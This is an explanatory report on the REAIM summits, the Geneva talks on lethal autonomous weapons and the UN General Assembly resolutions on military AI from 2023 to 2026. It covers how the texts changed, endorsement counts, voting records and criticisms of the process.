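# The REAIM Summits and the UN Resolutions on AI in the Military Domain

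## What is the REAIM track, and why did it begin?

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Seoul hosted the second in 2024 and the Spanish city of A Coruña the third in 2026, and Kenya plans to host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. The Netherlands and South Korea have also sponsored resolutions on the subject at the United Nations General Assembly. The summits and resolutions make up the REAIM track, and neither create legal duties for states.

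The REAIM track developed alongside older talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, and much of its purpose comes from what those talks cover and how they reach decisions.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

AI in the military domain means any military use of AI. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview from UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists decision support for military operations, counter-piracy, counter-terrorism and border security. An air force may use software to predict which engine parts will fail, so that mechanics can replace them in time. An intelligence unit may use image recognition to search hours of drone footage for vehicles. A headquarters may use a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends actions to a human commander. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite imagery with other sensor data and marks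 possible targets for officers to review.

Autonomous weapons are a narrower topic. They select and attack targets without further human action, and UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The Harpy, a small Israeli-made drone, has worked this way since the 1990s. It circles over an area and dives onto a radar when it detects the signal, using fixed rules rather than machine learning. Some attack drones can now use onboard image recognition to follow a target after the operator's radio link fails. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

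With a decision-support system, a person decides whether to act on the software's output before force is used, but that person may contribute little. An officer who approves a recommended target after looking at it for a few seconds is still formally the one who decides, and a bad recommendation can kill civilians just as a malfunctioning autonomous weapon can.

### The expert group in Geneva

The older talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. In 2016 its member states set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons to build on earlier informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The "experts" are mostly diplomats and officials who speak for their governments. Just Security's mid-2026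 analysis, *AI in the Military Domain*, says that other states and non-governmental organisations may attend, but only the convention's 128 parties take part in decisions.

Those decisions require consensus, so any one party can block a text by objecting. Many governments see this as protecting their national security, and according to Just Security, it is why major military states want to keep talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW and out of the General Assembly, which decides by majority. There is a serious case for the rule, because limits that Russia and the United States reject would not bind two of the largest developers of these weapons. But the rule also means that talks can move only as fast as the most reluctant party allows.

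The group's mandate is also narrow. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons, without settling whether that instrument would be binding. That wording does not cover logistics software, intelligence analysis, or systems that only recommend targets to a human commander.

### What the group agreed in September 2026

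The Netherlands has chaired the expert group since 2024, through Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, so it has had a leading role in both sets of talks. The chair developed a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

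The group adopted its final report at a session that formally ended on 4 September 2026. Some news reports date the agreement to 5 September, probably because the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that keeps the official date unchanged while talks continue. The report is non-binding, but The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) says that diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in over a decade of talks.

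The central definition, in paragraph 25, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair told delegates on the last day that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function.

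The boundary between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is not entirely clear. The phrase about human intervention appears to leave decision-support systems outside the definition as long as a person decides to attack, but in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points to a late change of wording. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which meant parts that the weapon needed in order to work. The final version covers components "operating together", a looser test. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a separate program may classify it and a third node may fire. Sari argues that the sensor and the program could count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they can pass data to one, and that states might then have to review their legality as they would for a new weapon. On that reading,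 whether analysis software falls within the definition could depend on whether it reports to an officer or passes data straight to an autonomous weapon.

The substantive rules drew mixed judgements. The draft that went into the September session would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also called for human judgement and control, and for realistic testing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported that draft as a basis for a treaty but found two large gaps, which it set out in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

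- The draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers.
- An earlier limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, had disappeared. Without it, an autonomous weapon might strike a civilian bus that had carried soldiers earlier but no longer did.

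After the session, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the adopted report understated the group's progress but gave negotiators enough to begin. Some governments thought they had conceded little. Turkey, for example, said on the final day that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant human control. It also repeated its view that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

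### The Review Conference of November 2026

The decision on a treaty fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, the designated chair of the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule ending in 2028. Support looked broad, as 163 countries had voted for a General Assembly committee resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

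A second article, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), describes how the wording changed over the week. A clear majority first backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. During the night from Friday to Saturday, the supporters made concessions in stages. They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then gave up the presumption. At about 2 a.m. the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

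The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left its legal status open. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that advocates international rules, so its verdict that Russia and the United States got what they wanted deserves some caution, though the outline is not in doubt. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says that around 100 countries favoured binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. One diplomat who attended told the agency that a protocol "remains a possibility". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

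The new mandate, like the old one, concerns autonomous weapons, so states that want international rules for decision-support systems still have to seek them elsewhere.

### Why the Netherlands and South Korea opened a second track

At the start of 2023, the expert group had eleven guiding principles, adopted in 2019, but no agreed definition of its subject. The General Assembly first considered military AI in 2024. Until then, according to UNODA, the discussion took place in smaller groups of states outside the UN. According to Just Security, the Netherlands started REAIM to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, bring in participants other than governments, and give states new momentum towards common norms.

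In *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution*, the Dutch government starts with the military value of AI. It describes AI as important for a strong, future-proof military and useful for making faster decisions, predicting behaviour and telling friend from foe. It then asks who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, whether anyone can trust it with life-and-death decisions, and how states can avoid a new arms race. The campaign against "killer robots" has a different starting point. The Netherlands wants armed forces to use AI under agreed norms, and it presents the UN resolution as a way to extend the discussion begun at REAIM to all countries.

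South Korea took a similar line. Opening the Seoul summit in September 2024, its defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said that AI dramatically improves an army's operational capability but compared it to a double-edged sword, because misuse can do great damage. South Korea also has practical reasons to want rules that allow military use of AI. It faces North Korea with a shrinking pool of conscripts, and its defence ministry is investing in AI and uncrewed systems partly to compensate. The link between these circumstances and Seoul's part in REAIM is an inference, but it is consistent with Kim's remarks.

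Governments lead the summits and decide whether to endorse the closing texts. Companies, academics, international organisations and civil society groups join the discussions. Companies belong there because they build much of the software and know how it fails. For the third summit, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026* set the goals of turning earlier principles into "effective and tangible measures" and deepening cooperation among experts from different regions and sectors.

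The format also avoids the CCW's veto, because a state that dislikes a summit text can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from doing so. In exchange, the organisers give up universality and any claim to bind the states that stay out. The summits are open to every state except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine, and some eligible states have not attended. Russia has since used its exclusion to argue against the whole process.

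### The US Political Declaration

The United States used the Hague summit in February 2023 to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Like the REAIM texts, it covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. But the United States drafted it and invited other governments to sign up, with no formal role for companies or civil society, and it reads more like a list of instructions for a defence ministry. Among other things, endorsing states undertake to review the legality of new systems, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, train operators, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revised version of November 2023 dropped the original's commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

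By the end of 2024 more than fifty states had endorsed the declaration, including the Netherlands, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but China and Russia had not. The United States has since suspended its work on the initiative, despite what Just Security calls "considerable traction among like-minded states". The suspension left REAIM as the main effort outside the UN to agree on norms for military AI as a whole.

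### What a General Assembly resolution can do

The other half of the REAIM track takes place in the UN General Assembly. Each of the 193 member states has one vote there, none has a veto, and most resolutions pass by a simple majority. The Assembly can record what most governments think about military AI, ask the Secretary-General to collect their views and write a report, and convene meetings on the subject. It can also create an open-ended working group, which every member state may join, or open negotiations on a treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

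The UN General Assembly cannot oblige a state to change its weapons or how it uses them. Its resolutions on weapons are recommendations, and even a treaty negotiated under the Assembly binds only the states that join it. The nuclear-armed states, for example, stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A majority in the Assembly can therefore start a process on military AI that the CCW's consensus rule would block, but it cannot make the main military powers take part.

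### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit in The Hague; the United States launches its Political Declaration |
| November 2023 | CCW parties instruct the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons |
| September 2024 | South Korea hosts the second summit in Seoul |
| 24 December 2024 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/239, its first on military AI |
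| December 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 80/58, which provides for informal exchanges |
| 4–5 February 2026 | Spain hosts the third summit in A Coruña, originally expected in 2025 |
| 15–17 June 2026 | States hold the informal exchanges in Geneva, where Kenya announces the fourth summit |
| 4 September 2026 | The CCW expert group adopts its text on autonomous weapons |
| 16–21 November 2026 | The CCW Review Conference agrees to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 |
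| April 2027 | Kenya is due to host the fourth summit in Nairobi |

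## What did the three summits agree, and has it changed anything?

Between 2023 and 2026 the summit texts became much more specific about how a defence ministry should test, review and supervise its AI systems. They also lost support. The third text leaves out two commitments from the second text, on human control over nuclear decisions and over the use of force. Some governments say the texts have helped them write national policies, but there is no public evidence that they have changed how any armed force fights.

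### How the texts changed

The Call to Action, which REAIM (2023) issued in The Hague, is mostly a statement of concern and intent. Its endorsers accept that humans must remain responsible for decisions made with AI, but most of its 25 points concern research, dialogue and the exchange of good practice. One point describes how armed forces may fall behind militarily if they adopt AI too slowly, but may cause accidental harm if they adopt it before testing it enough.

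The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit (REAIM, 2024) set out firmer principles. It names the branches of law that apply and identifies the uses that deserve most attention, including AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems for combat. On testing, however, the endorsers committed only to further discussion.

Pathways to Action, the REAIM text from A Coruña, is closer to a checklist. Nine of its 28 paragraphs explain how ministries can apply the principles in training, procurement, record-keeping and command.

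| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | International law in general | UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law; encouragement to develop legal reviews | Humanitarian law and human rights law; a direct call to conduct legal reviews |
| Human judgement | Human oversight, given people's limited time and capacity | Appropriate human involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force | Decision-support systems to support human judgement; degree of involvement depends on context |
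| Accountability | Humans remain responsible | Responsibility can never pass to machines | Audit trails, clear chains of command and a national focal point |
| Testing | A warning about adoption without enough testing | A commitment to discuss testing protocols | Testing rules in doctrine and procurement, tied to defined uses |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control and involvement in decisions on use | No mention |
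| Confidence-building | Exchange of good practice | Encouragement to develop measures | Shared policies, joint exercises, visits and crisis communication, all voluntary |

The 2026 text also mentions artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far outperform people. Paragraph 11 asks states to anticipate advances that could outpace their methods of checking whether a system is safe and reliable, but gives no guidance on what a ministry should do if that happens.

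The first two texts covered how armed forces collect, store and delete data, whereas the third concentrates on protecting data from tampering. It also drops the Blueprint's warnings about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, and its phrase about human "judgement and control over the use of force". At the close of the summit, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) still described human control over the use of force as essential, so Spain's position went further than the document it had just sponsored.

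### Nuclear weapons and the Global Commission

The Blueprint's nuclear wording was fairly strong. Its endorsers called it "especially crucial" to keep people involved in and in control of every important step in "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the analysis a leader sees before deciding. This matters because a false warning of an incoming attack could lead to disaster even if only a human can order a launch.

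The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government launched at the Hague summit, pressed for further steps. The government had asked it to clarify what military AI means and how states can develop and use it responsibly (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The title refers to the idea that safeguards belong in a system from the first planning stage, an approach the Pathways adopted.

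The Pathways include only two of the commission's five core recommendations, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. These are grounding military AI in law and ethics, and adopting national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The summit left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. Denise Garcia, a member of the commission, called at the summit for a ban on AI in decisions about nuclear use, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

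RSIS finds the omission of nuclear weapons unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That explains why they would refuse a treaty, but it explains less well why the Blueprint's softer wording was dropped, even though the United States had endorsed it.

Opposition from states without nuclear weapons may also have played a part. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended the five regional consultations before the third summit. She reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) that several Latin American and Caribbean states feared the Blueprint's wording could legitimise nuclear weapons. If the drafters removed that wording to win these states over, they had little success, since the only endorsers from the region were Chile, Ecuador and Panama.

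### A targeting system under the 2026 text

Suppose a ministry has endorsed the Pathways and wants to buy a decision-support system for targeting. The software combines drone video with intercepted phone signals and produces a ranked list of buildings that enemy fighters may be using. An officer approves or rejects each one.

**Training (paragraph 13).** The ministry would involve the system's future users in developing and testing it. Operators and their commanders would then learn its limits and complete a structured period of practice before real operations. They might learn, for example, that the software often mistakes a shared family phone for a fighter's. The ministry would decide how long the training lasts and whether trainees can fail it.

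**Risk assessment (paragraph 14).** The ministry would assess the legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and again if the fighting moved from farmland into a city. But it is only asked to "consider" such assessments, and a bad result would not oblige it to keep the system out of service.

Paragraph 15, on testing, is one of the more useful provisions because it links each system to the uses for which the ministry has tested it. Good results on armoured vehicles in open country would not justify using the software on apartment blocks. The ministry would still set the acceptable error rate, and it could keep the test results secret.

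**Legal review (paragraph 16).** Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The Pathways calls for such reviews where AI is involved. A missile clearly qualifies, but a ministry could argue that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, and skip the review.

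**Audit trails (paragraph 18).** The system would record which data led to each recommendation, who approved it and what happened next. Staff would also have a way to report incidents. The ministry would not have to show these records to a parliament, an outside investigator or the families of people killed.

Under paragraph 20, on the chain of command, the ministry would make clear which officer is responsible for a strike and which for maintaining the system. It would also consider procedures for investigating mistakes, though the text does not require it to punish anyone or pay compensation.

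A ministry that took all of this seriously would catch many errors before they killed anyone. But a ministry could also endorse the document and let an officer approve each target building after a few seconds, because the text sets no minimum review time and no daily limit on targets. Under paragraph 12, such systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, but each ministry decides how much judgement is enough.

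### Endorsements and the fall after Seoul

Counts of the countries that endorsed the Call to Action vary. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported more than 60 when the summit closed. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gave 57 a month later. The United States and China both endorsed it, although some reports from 2026 wrongly imply that China did not.

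In Seoul, 61 states supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The United States was among them but China was not, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*.

The third text had far fewer endorsements at first. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed it on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which includes Reuters reporting. By July, 45 states were on the official list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). France, Britain and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on it.

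| Text | At the close | Later count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | More than 60 | 57 (March 2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action | 61 | More than 60 (February 2026) | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action | 35 | 45 (July 2026) | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) notes that governments have not officially explained their choices. It attributes them partly to the text's content, because a detailed list of measures is harder to accept than broad principles. Afina, who advised on the process, likewise told Reuters that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. But the text leaves ministries much freedom, and its supporters include several states with serious military AI programmes, such as France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine.

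Timing also mattered. The summit slipped from late 2025 to February 2026, and RSIS believes it lost some momentum. Approval can also be slow. Afina found that endorsement may need clearance from several ministries, and a few states said they had first seen the Blueprint at the Seoul summit. Ten endorsements arrived after A Coruña, which suggests that delay explains part of the initial shortfall. It cannot explain all of it, because states had faced similar obstacles in Seoul and 61 endorsed in time.

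The United States withheld its own endorsement, and its policies probably discouraged other countries from endorsing too. Several attendees told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS points to fears at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are the five of the 27 EU members missing from Spain's list. The first four border Russia and depend heavily on American military support, so they had reason to avoid a dispute with Washington, though this is an inference from their position.

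States that declined to endorse the Blueprint were not always hostile to it. Many kept coming to the regional consultations, according to Afina. Some had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse an international text before writing one. Others saw REAIM as a Western-led project or preferred to negotiate at the UN.

### Evidence of influence on governments

Participants in the 2025 consultations told Afina that the first two summit texts had informed national strategies, guidelines for armed forces and Article 36 reviews. The clearest reported effect was in Africa, where many strategies addressing military AI appeared in 2024 and 2025. Participants there partly credited REAIM's 2024 consultations.

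This is the best evidence available, but it has limits. The governments described their own progress at meetings organised by REAIM's sponsors, and South Korea and Spain paid for the study. Afina's account of the impact does not name the countries, so outsiders cannot compare their policies with the summit texts. Many governments were also writing AI strategies for reasons unrelated to REAIM.

Having a national policy may also make states more likely to endorse. States that already had one told Afina that it had made endorsement easier. A list of endorsers with good policies would therefore prove little about REAIM's effect, because some had those policies first. The 2026 text mentions national focal points, but public examples of a ministry appointing one because of REAIM are hard to find.

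The summits could still plausibly influence smaller states. Most of the states that Afina heard from expect to buy military AI from abroad, and a ministry with few specialists can use the summit texts as a starting point for its questions to suppliers.

### Evidence from current wars

Reports from the battlefield are much less encouraging. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe three recent cases:

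- **Gaza:** Israel reportedly used an AI-assisted system called Lavender to select targets. Human rights organisations and a UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, in part through this system. Israel denies the allegations.
- **Ukraine:** In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians. It was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.
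- **Iran:** A US strike hit a school, allegedly because the target data was out of date. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and human reviewers missed the error. UN investigators see reasonable grounds to believe that the strike may have been a war crime.

The first two cases are weak evidence of whether REAIM works, since Russia was never invited and Israel has not endorsed the 2026 text. The Iranian case is more relevant because the United States had endorsed both earlier texts, which cover data quality, human oversight and operator training. If the reports are accurate, those endorsements did not prevent a failure of the kind the texts describe.

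Britain is a fairer test because it has endorsed the Pathways and is investing heavily in military AI. Its latest defence plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson were still urging the government to make testing mandatory and be open about how it uses military AI. This suggests that endorsing the Pathways had not settled either matter, at least in public.

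### Criticisms and replies

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) dismissed the expected outcome of the third summit as "unenforceable guidelines" and called for binding law on military AI. Some governments told Afina they worried that voluntary commitments would be implemented unevenly, particularly since the texts expect the same of states that build advanced systems and states that have none.

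The organisers present REAIM as a place to develop and test ideas that can support other negotiations. In 2023 the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, promised that the Netherlands would keep working towards international agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, was more cautious in A Coruña. He told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. A voluntary text does little to solve this problem, because no state can tell whether the others are keeping to the limits.

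The lack of monitoring is therefore the more serious weakness. None of the three texts requires endorsers to report what they have done, and REAIM has no permanent body to ask them. Some states also told Afina that they did not know whom to contact between summits. Even a short annual report from each endorser, covering its training, testing and legal reviews, would let others see whether the Pathways had made a difference. Participants in A Coruña hoped for a more modest step, a shared database of incidents, according to heise online.

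Companies' involvement in the summits has also drawn criticism. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that firms invited for their expertise may gain undue influence over the rules. Even if states make the final decisions, they may still depend on companies to tell them what is technically possible. Companies have also used the summits to promote their products. In The Hague they displayed them in a "Responsible Innovation Hub", and in Seoul, as the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledged, Korean firms promoted theirs at an exhibition in the hotel lobby.

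Speakers on the opening panel in A Coruña recommended much shorter procurement procedures so that armed forces could keep up with AI. Just Security objected that those procedures exist partly to check that equipment is safe and works as intended. The final text asks ministries to build testing into procurement and does not adopt the panel's advice, so industry did not get everything it wanted.

The organisers argue for including companies on practical grounds, since companies build the software and often maintain it after a sale. Governments in every region told Afina that they valued access to these companies. SIPRI accepts these benefits but argues that states need enough expertise of their own to set the terms and judge what companies tell them. The summit texts contain no rules on conflicts of interest, and adding some would be a simple place to start.

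### Plans for Nairobi

In February 2026 RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit. In June Kenya announced that it would host one on 14–15 April 2027, the first in Africa. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said the summit would concentrate on practical implementation through training and stronger institutions. Thigo also wants African perspectives to have more influence on the norms, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026).

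That agenda suits states that buy their systems abroad and have few specialists to assess them. Kenya held a preparatory event in New York with South Korea and the Netherlands. The Kenyan Ministry of Defence described the event in October 2026 in *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*. The ministry spoke of shared principles and partnerships but did not propose a way to check whether endorsers had carried out the Pathways.

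## How did the UN General Assembly take up military AI, and who objects?

The UN General Assembly has approached military AI in small steps. In 2024 it asked governments for their views, and in 2025 it called a three-day meeting in Geneva. In October 2026 its disarmament committee approved a "structured dialogue". More than 150 countries supported each step, but none opened negotiations on rules. Russia voted against the first two resolutions. The United States co-sponsored the first and voted against the second.

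### Resolution 79/239

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced their first draft resolution in October 2024 in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The committee includes every UN member and votes on each draft before the full Assembly does.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), covers military AI systems from early design to retirement and excludes civilian AI. The Assembly affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to "matters governed by it" at every stage. This confirms that armies using AI are still bound by their legal duties, but it leaves open what those duties require in practice. For example, humanitarian law already obliges commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but the resolution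 gives no guidance on how carefully an officer must check a target that software has recommended.

Most of the other paragraphs encourage states to do things they could already do, such as assessing the effects of military AI and discussing them with companies, academics and civil society. The Assembly also calls on states to voluntarily share good practice with developing countries. In the preamble, it names the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the technology to armed groups, but also mentions that AI could help armed forces protect civilians.

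In the resolution's most concrete paragraph, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI and report back in 2025, with a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". That focus kept the new process from competing directly with the CCW expert group.

The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to its voting record.

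### The Secretary-General's report

The report (A/80/78) came out in June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes it as the first on military AI by a UN Secretary-General. The Assembly had asked for a summary of governments' views and a catalogue of existing and proposed norms, with the submissions themselves in an annex. It had also invited companies, scientists, civil society and the ICRC to contribute.

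Governments broadly agreed that international law applies to military AI and that people must remain responsible for its use, but they disagreed about whether new binding rules were necessary. In its submission, Russia objected to the resolution and to the initiative as a whole. Secretary-General António Guterres concluded that states should start a dedicated and inclusive process on the subject, which went further than the resolution's sponsors were then proposing.

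### Resolution 80/58

The sponsors' second resolution mainly added a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026. States would discuss the report's conclusions there, including proposals for norms and "next steps", according to the operative paragraphs that UNODA quotes. International organisations, the ICRC, academics, civil society and industry could also take part. The mix of participants resembled that of a REAIM summit, except that Russia could attend. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the meeting had a mandate from the Assembly, unlike the earlier talks outside the UN.

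The Dutch representative told the First Committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies. The sponsors therefore wanted a gradual approach and did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). By then 63 countries had co-sponsored the draft. The UN Secretariat put the cost of the meeting at about $77,600, most of it for interpretation and documents.

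On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

That majority would probably shrink if the sponsors asked for more. On the same day, the Assembly voted on a separate resolution about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, in which it demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems. The resolution passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain and France, which both endorsed REAIM's 2026 text, voted against it, as did Russia and the United States.

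| Text | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | A report on governments' views |
| Resolution 80/58 (2025) | Approved on 6 November | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Three days of informal exchanges |
| 2026 text | 171 for | No widely reported result by 4 December | A "structured dialogue" |

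### The informal exchanges of June 2026

The meeting took place on 15–17 June. According to the UNODA (2026) agenda, the first session was meant to give delegations a shared starting point. Officials introduced the resolution and the Secretary-General's report before the Netherlands and South Korea spoke. Russia and China attended, as did states from every region, researchers and companies, but the United States did not.

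Much of the discussion concerned systems already in use. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that speakers discussed the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants feared that such software speeds up decisions so much that officers have too little time to judge them, which could lead to civilian deaths or unintended escalation. Many also insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

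Proposals at the meeting ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information between governments. Participants also considered a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on what to do, though most agreed that further consultations would be useful.

States agreed more on procedure. Just Security found that most wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Several wanted it to focus on a few topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to consider the options before the Assembly's autumn session.

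UNODA had to give the First Committee a written factual summary of the meeting. Such a summary records what participants said without committing any government to it.

### The 2026 text

The sponsors then had to choose whether to wait for the CCW Review Conference, which would decide the future of the talks on autonomous weapons in mid-November. Many states wanted to know the result before committing to a new process on military AI. But according to the timetable in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), drafts were due by 15 October and the committee planned to finish voting by 6 November. Waiting would have delayed the sponsors by most of a year.

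They chose an intermediate step. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, written for the South Korean government's website, that the committee approved a third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

The term suggests a process more regular than a single three-day meeting but less formal than an open-ended working group, which would normally have an elected chair and a mandate to agree on recommendations. The importance of this difference will depend on how long the dialogue lasts and whether it can adopt its own conclusions.

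The full Assembly must also approve the text. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Korean-language report on a Chinese resolution about the peaceful uses of technology, shows that the Assembly was already voting on the committee's texts by 4 December. Given the committee vote, the military AI text is very unlikely to fail.

### The United States and sovereignty

The US position has reversed. UN General Assembly records list the United States among the 22 original sponsors of the October 2024 draft. A year later, Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, described "notable opposition" by the United States and Russia to the committee's texts. The second resolution added little beyond a short meeting, so the January 2025 change of administration in Washington explains the reversal better than any change in the wording.

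According to Just Security, the United States argued when the second resolution came to a vote that settling the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. It gave similar reasons in 2026 for opposing an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, where all member states discuss disarmament and make recommendations.

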